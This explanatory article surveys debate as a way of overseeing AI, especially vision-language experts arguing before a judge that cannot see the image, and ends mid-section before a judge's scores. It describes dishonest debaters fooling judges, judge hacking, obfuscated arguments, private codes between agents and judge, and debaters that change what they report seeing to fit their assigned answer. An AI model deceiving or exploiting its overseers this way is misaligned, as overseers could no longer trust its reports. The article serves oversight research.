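# Debate between expert models before a limited judge as oversight for multimodal AI

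## What is debate as a way of supervising AI, and what changes when images are involved?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models that might one day be more capable than the people overseeing them. Most experiments since then have used text. A smaller, newer group of studies applies debate to images, which the arguing models can see and the judge either cannot see or sees less well.

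### Rewarding answers that nobody has checked

Developers shape AI models largely through feedback. Someone marks an answer good or bad, and training makes similar answers more or less likely. This works only if the marks are right. Irving and colleagues point out that some tasks are easy to supervise because a person can demonstrate them. Others, like making a robot do a backflip, are too hard to demonstrate, but a person can recognise when they go well. For some tasks, a person can neither demonstrate the task nor recognise a good answer, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice.

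Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks like these, which the supervisor cannot reliably check alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of medical advice. A large language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with plenty of outdated and debunked material. The problem is how a group of people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. They cannot do this just by marking the answers that sound right to them.

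The rest of this discussion uses a much smaller example from *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), which pairs a photograph of a red and white boat carrying passengers along a canal with the question "Is the blue umbrella under the black umbrella?" This task is called visual question answering, and the systems that do it are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Anyone who can see the photograph can check the model's answer in a second, but a supervisor who sees only the answer can't tell whether it is right. "Yes" and "no" look equally plausible, and a long answer with confident detail about the umbrellas looks more plausible than either, whether or not the detail is accurate.

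The same problem arises in a more serious example from Irving and colleagues, who ask whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports cosmic inflation.

### How a debate runs

The models that argue are the experts. In the 2018 proposal, a debate about the umbrellas would go like this:

1. Both experts receive the question and the photograph.
2. Each states an answer, say "yes" from one and "no" from the other.
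3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One expert's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Debate is a training procedure in which a model argues against a copy of itself and is rewarded according to the judge's decisions. After training, users can skip the argument, because the model's opening answer should already be one that would hold up in a debate.

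Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first model points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to list everything that bears on the choice. The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and because each model picks its best objection, the outcome is evidence about the rest of the tree.

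### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A false answer needs further false statements to support it, and the opponent has to expose only one of them.

Their clearest example comes from arithmetic. Suppose an expert gives a count of the prime numbers below one million, and the judge can do little more than add, subtract and test one number at a time. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false, so the opponent names that half and asks the expert to split it again. After about twenty splits, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge can expose the false claim by testing it.

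The general version borrows from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Let q be the question and H a check that the judge can carry out quickly. A judge working alone can settle only what H(q) settles. If one expert may supply an argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some argument passes the check. If an opponent may then reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some argument passes the check whatever the opponent replies. Each extra turn lets the judge settle harder questions. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With a single expert whose argument the judge checks, it covers only the class NP. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies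 and do not expect practical machine learning to reach that far.

The claim about lies needs several things to be true, and each of them can fail.

Debate depends on the opponent being able to find the flaw in a false argument. An expert much stronger than its opponent could lie in ways the opponent cannot refute, which is one reason to pit a model against a copy of itself. Even equal strength may not be enough. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original framework gave the honest side an unrealistic amount of computation, exponential in the size of the problem. It presents protocols in which the honest side can win with a polynomial amount even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. A remaining practical worry is obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that the opponent cannot pin down, so the opponent's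 failure to refute a claim does not prove the claim is true. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) leaves this problem for work on harder questions.

The judge has to recognise the flaw once the opponent has pointed it out. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, and they may lose track of a long exchange even when they can follow each step. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also raises the question of whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception.

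For debate to work, the judge must also have something to check. The dispute about primes comes down to one number that the judge can test. Irving and colleagues use a coin flip to show the opposite case. If two experts have seen how the coin landed and the judge never will, "heads" and "tails" are equally easy to defend, however skilled the honest expert is. Of the assumptions behind debate, this is the one that images make hardest to meet.

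### What debate has to beat

A judge can often be right after a debate without having learned anything from it. For example, a model that has never received a photograph will say no when asked whether the snow in it is purple, and will nearly always be right. Experimenters therefore compare debate with direct answering, in which the judge answers without hearing any expert. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes a similar comparison by recording the judge's accuracy before and after the debate.

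If a judge does better with debate than with direct answering, the improvement may come from hearing an expert at all, not from hearing opposing arguments. Consultancy tests for this by having one expert argue for one answer. The judge can question the expert but hears nobody on the other side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that consultancy is also the protocol closest to ordinary use, since a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position.

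A judge's accuracy with a consultant depends a good deal on whether the consultant is assigned its answer or chooses it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) ran every question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one. This was meant to simulate the worst case for training on human feedback, where the human cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge who believed every consultant would then score exactly 50%. When the consultant chose its own answer, it was right on 71% of the questions with images, so the same judge would have scored 71% on them. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy with assigned answers is probably a weak baseline. Beating it is therefore weaker evidence for debate than beating direct answering.

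### Knowing less and being less able

A judge can be at a disadvantage in two ways. In an information gap, the judge lacks evidence that the experts have. In many text debates, for example, the experts have read a story, while the judge gets only the question and whatever the experts choose to tell it. In a capability gap, the judge has the same evidence as the experts but is less able to use it, such as when it can read a mathematics problem but cannot solve it.

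The umbrella question can involve either an information gap or a capability gap. The gap is one of information if the judge is a text-only model that reads the arguments but never receives the photograph, which is called a blind judge. It is one of capability if the judge is a weak vision-language model that receives the photograph but confuses "under" with "behind". The second case is realistic. *Seeing Isn't Believing* tested vision-language models as evaluators of other models' output and found them unreliable at catching fine-grained errors, including spatial ones.

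In 2018, few AI systems could outperform people at anything worth debating, so Irving and colleagues proposed hiding evidence from the judge, using an information gap to stand in for a capability gap. Kenton and colleagues argue that this substitution limits what such experiments can show, because the lasting difference between people and highly capable AI is likely to include mathematics, logic and creativity. Results may not carry over because an expert can close an information gap by passing on the missing fact, whereas closing a capability gap requires making its reasoning simple enough for the judge to follow. A judge who benefits from being given facts may gain nothing from simplified reasoning.

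### What images change

When the hidden evidence is a text, experts can quote it word for word. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a software tool checked whether a quoted passage appeared in the source article. An expert could still choose passages misleadingly, but the judge could tell if it had invented one.

A photograph has no sentences to quote, so an expert who argues that the blue umbrella is under the black one has to describe what it sees in its own words, and that description is already an interpretation. "Under" might mean lower in the picture or physically beneath. A blind judge can consider whether an expert contradicts itself or whether its account is plausible, but it cannot compare the description with the image. Agreement between the experts on other points does not help much either. Adhikari and Lapata print the openings of two models' descriptions of the boat photograph.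 Both openings mention a red and white boat on what is probably a canal, but neither mentions an umbrella.

Vision-language models also hallucinate, meaning they describe things that are not in the image. A hallucinating expert may be reporting the image as accurately as it can, so the argument that debate makes lying a losing strategy does not readily apply to it. An opponent that read the image correctly has to point out the error, and the blind judge must then weigh two fluent accounts without seeing the image. If both experts make the same mistake, they don't disagree about it, and the judge never learns of it. Copies of a single model suit debate because they are evenly matched, but they seem especially likely to share mistakes. Adhikari and Lapata concede that an eloquent model with hallucinated descriptions can lead their judge to false conclusions.

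Debate over images may still work. The judge in the 2018 example never sees the coin, but an experimenter can show the judge part of a picture. Irving and colleagues did this in their first experiment by having the debaters reveal single pixels. Even if the judge sees none of the image, a false description of a complicated scene may be hard to keep consistent when the other debater challenges it, though only experiments can show how often.

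### Better verdicts and better models

Those experiments test whether the judge picks better answers after a debate than it would alone, with a single consultant, or by adopting one expert's answer. Separately, they test whether models improve when developers train them on the judge's verdicts.

Training models on a judge's verdicts may not improve them, even if most of the verdicts are right. Suppose a judge answers most umbrella questions correctly but tends to side with whichever account has more detail. Its verdicts are useful as one-off advice. But if they are used as reward, experts learn to add detail, real or invented, and the verdicts become less reliable as they do. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by giving correct answers is called judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues note that they only prompted existing models to debate, whereas the theory's guarantees apply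 only to debaters whose training on the judge's signal has converged.

Training can also use the judge's written explanation, not just its choice of winner. Adhikari and Lapata turn this explanation into a reasoning trace, a chain of reasons leading to an answer, and train vision-language models to produce such traces from the image and the question. The trace for the boat photograph gives the answer yes, placing the black umbrella at the front of the boat and the blue one directly below it, partly hidden. It reads as if written by someone looking at the picture, although the model that wrote it was text-only.

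## What did the first debates over images show?

In the first debate experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues found that a judge with very little evidence did much better when two opponents chose that evidence than when it was chosen at random. But the debaters could only name a digit and show the judge real pieces of the picture. People or models arguing about an image in words don't have that restriction.

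### Digits a few pixels at a time

Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of the digits 0 to 9 in white on black. They first trained a judge, a small neural network, to name a digit from four or six pixels chosen at random from those that were not black. The network received one grid marking the positions of these pixels and another giving their brightness, with zeros everywhere else. It named the right digit 48.2% of the time with four random pixels and 59.4% with six, compared with about 10% for guessing.

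After that, the judge stayed fixed, because training it together with the debaters would have required the correct labels during the debates, and debate is meant to work without them.

Both debaters see the whole digit. The honest one names the right digit, and the other names a wrong one. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge has four or six. The judge's network scores all ten digits, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins, regardless of the other eight scores.

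The debaters chose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search rather than with a trained model. This method, used in game-playing programs, tries out many continuations before each move. Here it tried 10,000 per move, and the judge scored the end of each one. If the search has tried a pixel n times out of N tries from the same position, a bonus proportional to √N/(1 + n) steers it towards pixels it has tried less often. The debater then plays the pixel that the search tried most often. Since the search could use the real judge on the real test image, the results show what happens under very strong play, and a trained debater might do worse.

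In an example from OpenAI's summary of Irving and colleagues' work, the image shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which looks much the same in both digits. The honest debater reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s have nothing, and the judge correctly chooses 5.

An example with invented numbers shows how one pixel from the honest debater can outweigh several from the liar. Suppose a pixel on the bottom curve is lit in 60% of 6s and 50% of 5s, so revealing it multiplies the odds in favour of 6 by 1.2. Suppose a pixel at the top right is lit in 5% of 6s and 50% of 5s, so revealing it multiplies the odds in favour of 5 by 10. If the judge starts at even odds and treats the pixels as independent, three bottom-curve pixels from the liar bring the odds to about 1.7 to 1 for 6. One top-right pixel from the honest debater then changes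 them to nearly 6 to 1 for 5. To offset it, the liar would need a stroke that 6s have and 5s lack, which a picture of a 5 seldom contains.

### What committing to a label changes

Irving and colleagues also ran a version where the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. In this version, the judge chose among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. The table gives the judge's accuracy on random pixels and the honest debater's win rate in both versions, averaged over games where it moved first and games where it moved second.

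| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, no commitment | Debate, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

If the liar does not have to name a digit first, it can start with pixels that suit several digits and then argue for whichever wrong one the honest debater's replies have not ruled out. Once the liar has named a digit, the honest debater can look for the pixel that rules it out.

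Commitment accounts for about half of the improvement over random pixels when the judge sees six pixels, and more than two thirds when it sees four. The version without commitment is more comparable to random pixels, because the judge picks from ten digits in both. The often-quoted jump from 59.4% to 88.9% therefore combines the effect of better pixels with the effect of an easier question.

The experimenters also made the committed version hard for the honest debater by playing nine games per image, one for each wrong digit, and counting the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies worked. Taking the best of nine noisy results favours the liar, so they averaged three runs of each game. Without the averaging, the honest debater's win rates were slightly lower, at 83.8% with four pixels and 87.7% with six.

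Moving second helped the honest debater, especially without commitment. With four pixels and no commitment, it won 68.4% of games when it moved second but only 51.0% when it moved first, barely better than random pixels. With commitment, it won 86.7% moving second and 83.8% moving first.

The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 easily passed for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rule against revealing black pixels was the cause. The best evidence that a digit is not an 8 is a black, empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest debater could not show it. An honest expert can therefore lose because the protocol doesn't let it show the evidence that would refute the lie.

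The experiment also assigned each debater an honest or dishonest role, so no debater learned to be honest. Honesty usually wins in this game, which is a reason to expect that training would favour it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits Kovařík with the next step, using debate to train an image classifier.

### How much the opponent adds

The 2018 comparison did not include consultancy, in which a single agent chooses the pixels the judge sees. One agent choosing good pixels might help the judge as much as two opponents do, and comparing debate with random pixels gives little evidence about whether it would.

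A later forum post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, reruns the experiment with this baseline. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four. The agents search the whole game tree, and the consultant or first debater may claim whichever digit it can best defend. With a judge trained on random cells and then held fixed, accuracy on MNIST was 60.6% for random cells, 90.4% for consultancy and 89.9% for a four-turn debate, so adding an opponent did not improve accuracy here.

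The answer the first debater chose to defend was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the consultant's. This matters if the purpose of debate is to make the expert's own answer trustworthy. The difference was much larger on a version of the digits processed to remove simple statistical cues, at 93.3% compared with 72.0%. A strong consultant could find rare sets of cells that fooled the judge, and an opponent who chose half the cells made this harder.

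However, averaging the judge's predictions over every possible choice of four cells gave 93.5% on the ordinary digits without any strategic choice of evidence, and debate beat this by less than two percentage points. Most of debate's advantage over consultancy seems to come from preventing the agent from exploiting the judge, and very little from the argument and counterargument that the complexity theory describes.

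The comparison between debate and consultancy changed again when the judges learned from evidence that the agents had selected. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* trained a judge this way and told it which digits the agents claimed. The judge reached 94.4% accuracy on MNIST with a consultant and at most 94.1% with debaters. These experiments used small networks and small images, and a judge that could follow a longer argument might gain more from debate. Still, the original result is better evidence that strategic agents can select useful pixels than that they need to oppose each other.

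### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues tried something closer to real debate, with people in all three roles. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. One player has to lie about which animal it is. The players can say anything and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each player may also reveal one pixel, which the website ensures is genuine.

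In Irving and colleagues' example, an honest player says that an image shows a cat, and a liar says it shows a dog. The honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle in the image is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit that it is an eye, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, which the honest player reveals.

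Although each player can reveal only one pixel, the players can describe many in words without revealing them. If a player's claim about a pixel's colour is false, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win. An opponent who leaves the claim alone has in effect accepted it.

Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie to players who knew the game, and the honest player usually won. But these were informal games within OpenAI, and Irving and colleagues published no win rates and no comparison with a judge who heard only one player. They also usually had to help the liar by limiting how fast the judge could ask for information, because people find it hard to make up a detailed false picture on the spot. A language model may not find this hard, so part of the honest player's advantage could come from human liars being slow.

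The game also works best when a pixel's colour can settle the disagreement. If the players agree that a patch is green but one calls it an eye and the other calls it grass, revealing a green pixel doesn't show who is right. The judge has to decide which interpretation fits the surrounding shapes, relying on the players' descriptions and its own knowledge of cats and dogs.

### Why a sentence is weaker evidence than a pixel

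In the digit game, the liar can choose a misleading pixel but cannot invent one, so the honest debater only has to find a pixel that is evidence against the liar's answer, without proving that it is real. In the debate about the boat photograph, a debater can make up details, and a judge who cannot see the photograph cannot check them.

The cat-or-dog game allows false statements, but the threat of a revealed pixel discourages them. Without that threat, a short, consistent lie is much less likely to be exposed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* calls the digit results promising but asks whether debate's central assumption holds outside domains where statements are easy to fact-check. In some later experiments, debaters submit crops and boxes from the image, which restores part of the check that the revealed pixel provided.

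### How much selected evidence can prove

Genuine evidence can still mislead when someone selects it for that purpose. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) work out how much a judge can learn from pieces of an image that others have chosen. The names Merlin and Arthur come from a type of interactive proof in complexity theory. Arthur is a classifier that sees only the piece sent by Merlin or Morgana. Merlin sends pieces that should lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana sends pieces that should lead it to the wrong one. Arthur does not know which of them sent a piece, and it may answer "Don't know!"

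Morgana's role is to stop Merlin and Arthur from developing a private code. Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in both. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, although neither patch is evidence of the class. Morgana breaks the code by sending the sky from a picture of a boat. To avoid being fooled, Arthur has to stop trusting both patches, and Merlin has to send pieces that distinguish boats from islands.

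Two measurements on test images show how well this works:

- **Completeness** is how often Arthur names the right class from Merlin's piece. Let m be his failure rate, taken from whichever class is worse.
- **Soundness** is how often Arthur avoids naming the wrong class when the piece comes from Morgana. Let f be the rate at which she fools him, again in the worse class.

The theorem turns these into a guarantee about precision. Take an image, note the piece Merlin picks, and find all the images that contain the same piece. Precision is the average share of them that belong to the original image's class. At 100% the piece settles the class, while at 50%, with two equally common classes, it is worthless. For two classes, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

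precision ≥ 1 − m − rf / (1 − m + rf/B)

where B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller and r = κ/α combines two quantities explained below. If Merlin fails on 5% of images, Morgana succeeds on 5%, the classes are equal and r is 1, precision is at least 90%. If r is 10, the guarantee falls to about 60%, little better than a coin toss.

The first quantity, α, compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on images where she could use one of his pieces. If she is much worse than Merlin at finding such pieces, α is small, and Arthur's resistance to her proves little. Debate likewise requires an opponent strong enough to find the flaw.

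The second, κ, measures a property of the data called asymmetric feature correlation. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with the classes "one fish or many fruit" and "one fruit or many fish". Suppose the first class has six pictures that each show a different single fish and one picture of six fruit, and the second class has the reverse. Each fish appears once in each class, so seeing one tells Arthur nothing about the class. Merlin can still signal the class by sending a fish for the first and a fruit for the second, and this fails on only two of the fourteen pictures. Morgana can expose the trick only on those two pictures. In this example, κ is 6.

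The practical guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that κ is not large and α is not close to zero. Wäldchen and colleagues cannot currently check whether a real dataset has a small κ, though they conjecture that exploiting a large κ would be computationally hard for Merlin. In their tests on pairs of MNIST digits, measured precision always stayed above the bound calculated under this assumption. The bound was close to the measured precision for large pieces and loose for very small ones.

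The theorem as it stands does not apply to debate. Arthur judges each piece separately, whereas the judge in a debate sees evidence from both sides together, which makes a private code possible again. Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample using images with two numbered pixels. The image (3, 4) belongs to one class and (3, 2) to the other, and every pixel value appears equally often in both classes. Merlin always reveals the smaller number, and Arthur always picks the image with the largest total that fits what he has seen. For (3, 4), Merlin reveals the 3 and Arthur picks (3, 4). If Morgana reveals the 4, that only confirms his choice.

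Arthur is right every time in the counterexample, which shows that a debate judge can be accurate even when the winning evidence would mean nothing to someone who did not know the code. The 2018 debaters could not develop such a code with their judge, because it had learned from random pixels and stayed fixed. A judge trained alongside its debaters might learn one.

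## How does a debate between models that see and a judge that cannot see work?

In Adhikari and Lapata's protocol, the judge never receives any part of the image. It reads what two experts have written about the image and uses a scoring guide to decide which statements to accept. The experts debate only questions they already disagree on, and each defends the answer it gave before the debate.

### From question to verdict

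The protocol works on one pair of experts at a time, Mᵢ and Mⱼ. Each dataset item x consists of a question q and an image I.

1. Each expert answers every question on its own. Expert i's answer is y(Mᵢ(x)).
2. The experimenters keep the items on which y(Mᵢ(x)) ≠ y(Mⱼ(x)). These items are the pair's disagreement set.
3. Each expert writes a description of the image, dᵢ or dⱼ.
4. In round one, each expert receives the question, the image and the answer it must defend, and argues for that answer from what it can see.
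5. In round two, each expert also receives both arguments from round one and writes a rebuttal.
6. The judge J receives the question, the transcript and the two descriptions. It writes a verdict with its reasons, ψ = J(tₙ, q, dᵢ, dⱼ), and its answer is y(ψ).

The transcript tₙ lists both experts' statements from the first n rounds. Here n is 2, because longer debates would not fit in the experts' context windows.

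An expert's statement in round k is Mᵢ(tₖ₋₁, x), so it depends on earlier rounds but not on what the opponent writes in the same round. This prevents either side from having the last word, which may matter. When debaters took turns in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. Kenton and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between simultaneous and turn-based debate.

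The judge receives the descriptions, but the formula for the experts' statements does not include them. According to this formula, an expert never reads its opponent's description and so cannot challenge it.

In round one, each expert is told to list everything in the image that bears on the question, including the objects' positions, colours and sizes, and then to build an argument from the list. In round two, each is told to identify where it agrees and disagrees with its opponent and to respond to each disagreement using evidence from the image. Both prompts include a warning that a blind judge will decide. The statements are short, averaging about 160 to 180 tokens (words or pieces of words) in round one and 230 to 310 in round two.

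No step uses the correct answer. Adhikari and Lapata need it only afterwards, to measure how often the judge was right.

### Four small experts and a larger judge

The experts are four open vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each: Molmo-7B-O, Molmo-7B-D, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Adhikari and Lapata chose models of similar size whose training gave them different strengths. The Molmo models describe images in detail and can point to locations in them, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasons better. The four models form six pairs, and each pair has a disagreement set for each of three datasets.

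| Dataset | What it tests | Questions | Experts' accuracy | Disagreements per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Perception and cognition, in 14 kinds of yes/no task | 2,374 | 70.1–82.9% | 621–805 |
| MathVista | Mathematical reasoning about figures, with material from 28 older datasets | 540 | 40.0–70.3% | 216–326 |
| MMMU | College-level knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 847 | 38.4–46.8% | 460–535 |

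Adhikari and Lapata left out questions that call for a free-form answer, but the remaining questions still differ a good deal in how much they depend on seeing the image. One MME question asks whether a picture shows a place with a tower, and a blind judge can only go by what the experts report. Another asks whether a picture shows Python code. The picture contains a line that prints "Hello, C++!", and if both experts copy the line correctly but disagree about the language, the judge can recognise the Python itself. An MMMU question asks how many molecules of saccharin a given supply of atoms can make. A text-only model that knows saccharin's chemical formula could work that out without a debate.

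The judge is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a text-only model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. It has more than four times as many parameters as any of the experts. An earlier preprint, *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), described the work as weaker models supervising stronger ones, whereas the published version describes it as blind models supervising sighted ones. The later wording fits better because the judge lacks the image but may well be better than the experts at following an argument. The experiment therefore tests supervision by a judge with less information, and provides little evidence about supervision by a less capable judge.

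Adhikari and Lapata introduced debates in which vision-language models argue before a judge that cannot see the images. They believe they were the first to study debate in a multimodal setting, but Kenton and colleagues had already run debates on MMMU in 2024, with a judge that could see the images.

### Defending one's own answer

In earlier experiments, researchers usually told each debater which answer to defend. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. For each question, they assigned the correct answer to one debater and the most tempting wrong answer to the other. They then swapped the assignments, because some answers are easier to defend than others.

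Adhikari and Lapata object that assigning experts answers to defend amounts to role-playing. It also becomes awkward when a question has four or five options, because someone has to choose which wrong answer an expert will defend. If the experts instead defend the answers they gave themselves, they debate only when those answers differ, and nobody has to know the correct answer to set up the debate. This makes the protocol closer to a situation in which people need scalable oversight.

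The drawback is that both experts may be wrong. On a yes/no question, one of two disagreeing experts is right, but on a multiple-choice question they can choose different wrong answers. The judge may therefore pick an option that neither expert defended, though it has heard no argument for that option and cannot check it against the image.

The open debate of Kenton and colleagues is a compromise in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given and the other must argue the opposite side, even if it disagrees.

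Adhikari and Lapata use "belief" to mean the answer an expert gives when asked. Carro and colleagues used a stricter test in text debates on moral and other subjective questions. They asked four models each of 300 questions five times, took each model's most common answer, and then asked again in different words. They discarded every question on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. Questions about what is in a picture should produce steadier answers than moral dilemmas, but a single answer is still weak evidence of a settled view.

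All four models in that experiment were more persuasive when they argued for the view they already held. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. But they also point out that a debater who believes a wrong answer could argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one, so the difficulty of lying is little help when a debater sincerely misreads an image.

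The prompts also present each expert's own answer as an assigned one. They instruct the expert to find support for "the answer assigned to you", without mentioning that the expert gave this answer itself or inviting it to look again and concede.

### Errors that never reach a debate

Mistakes that both experts share never enter their disagreement set. The published figures for MME allow an estimate of how common these mistakes are, because every answer in MME is yes or no.

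Molmo-7B-D and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are both wrong on about 8.9% of the 2,374 MME questions, or roughly 210 of them, assuming that they always answered yes or no. Molmo-7B-D is wrong on 26.8% of the questions and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 17.1%, which adds up to 43.9 percentage points. They disagree on 621 questions, or 26.2%, and exactly one of them is wrong on each of those. The remaining 17.7 points come from questions that both got wrong, each counted twice.

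Those 210 questions make up about half of all the mistakes made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most accurate of the four experts. Even a judge that decided every debate correctly would not correct them. The share is similar when Qwen2.5-VL-7B is paired with the other two experts, at 47% with LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 55% with Molmo-7B-O.

Better experts may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Mistakes were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate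 models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

These results come from text questions, so they do not measure how often vision-language models misread an image in the same way. If the pattern holds for images, stronger experts will make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. Fewer disagreements would then be weak evidence that the answers no longer need checking.

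### Questioning one expert

The comparison protocol is an interactive consultancy. One expert describes the image and argues for its own answer, and the judge replies with probing questions. The consultancy also lasts two rounds, and the judge chooses an answer after each. Adhikari and Lapata run it on the same disagreement sets, once with each expert in the pair, and average the judge's accuracy over the two runs.

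Consultancy is normally easier for the judge when consultants choose their own answers, but that benefit disappears here because the disagreement sets contain only questions on which the experts differ. On a yes/no question, one of the two consultants must be wrong, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right half the time, as with assigned answers. On a multiple-choice question, both may be wrong, so such a judge scores below 50%.

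Consultancy is therefore a weak baseline here too. It also gives the judge only one model's description of the image, while a debate provides descriptions from two different models. If the judge does better after a debate, the improvement could come from the second description rather than the rebuttals.

### How the judge scores an argument

Because the judge cannot compare a statement with the image, Adhikari and Lapata give it a rubric based on argumentation theory, the study of what makes an argument good. The judge first lists each debater's premises, meaning the observations on which the debater bases its argument. It then gives every premise three scores, from 1 for low to 3 for high, and explains each one:

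- Relevance is high if the premise helps to support or reject the answer in dispute.
- Acceptability is high if the premise makes sense on common-sense grounds. A premise that contradicts another premise from the same debater must score low.
- Credibility is high if the premise gives a lot of detail. A premise that comes from the debater's written description instead of the image must score low.

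The judge discards any premise that does not score 3 on all three. It then gives a fourth score for consistency with the debater's own description. A premise may add to the description but not contradict it. Finally, the judge decides which answer the remaining premises support.

The paper's main text lists slightly different criteria: consistency, relevance and logical sufficiency, meaning that the premises provide enough evidence for the conclusion. The prompt doesn't score sufficiency, so a set of premises could pass every test and still not prove the answer.

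None of the scores measures whether a premise is true. A judge can use them to catch an expert that contradicts itself or brings up something irrelevant. But if an expert mistakes one umbrella for another in both its description and its argument, the scores will not expose the mistake. The credibility score could make this problem worse, because a model can describe something it hallucinated in as much detail as something it saw. A judge that has never seen the image has little chance of telling whether an observation came from the image or from the description.

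### Two states on a map

Adhikari and Lapata print one complete debate, with Molmo-7B-O as debater A and Molmo-7B-D as debater B. The image is a map of the United States on which darker states have more hospital beds per million people. The debaters disagree about New Jersey and Georgia, with A defending "no" and B defending "yes". The paper includes neither the question nor the correct answer, but the debaters' closing sentences suggest that "yes" means New Jersey has fewer beds than Georgia.

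| | Debater A, defending "no" | Debater B, defending "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Round one | Georgia is darker and so has more beds | New Jersey is darker and so has more beds |
| Round two | New Jersey is darker and so has more beds | Georgia is darker and so has more beds |

On this reading, each debater gives evidence for its opponent's answer in round one. Debater A infers from the shading that Georgia probably has more beds than New Jersey, but in the next step concludes that Georgia does not.

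In round two, each debater has read the other's first argument but not the second, and each switches to the other's original claim about the map. Because both switch at the same time, they still disagree. Debater B repeats several of debater A's sentences almost word for word.

The map did not change between rounds, so at least one account from each debater is false. The second accounts fit the answers that the debaters had to defend, which suggests that the models changed what they reported seeing to suit their conclusions. An expert allowed to defend its own answer may still report observations it did not make.

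A judge following the rubric should notice that each debater has contradicted itself about which state is darker. The judge must then score those premises low on acceptability and disregard them. The debaters still agree that the map shows hospital beds, that darker means more beds, and that New Jersey is in the northeast. As in the debate about prime numbers, the dispute has narrowed to a single fact, but here the judge has no way to check it. In the cat-or-dog game, a player could have revealed one pixel from a state to undermine any false claim about its colour.

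Debater B also argues that the northeast has greater healthcare needs and a denser population, which usually go with more hospital beds. This argument comes from general knowledge, not the map. Debater B repeats it in round two, where it counts against the claim that New Jersey has fewer beds. The judge might still rely on it, or on its own knowledge of the two states, and its verdict would then not be based on the image. Adhikari and Lapata do not print the verdict for this debate.

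### Grey cars and minivans

The paper does print a verdict for another question: "Is the number of gray cars less than the number of small metallic minivans?" Debater A counts two grey cars and one minivan and answers yes, claiming that two is less than one. Debater B says that one of the grey "cars" is a tandem bicycle and the other is the minivan. That leaves one car and one minivan, so the answer is no.

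The judge gives these scores:

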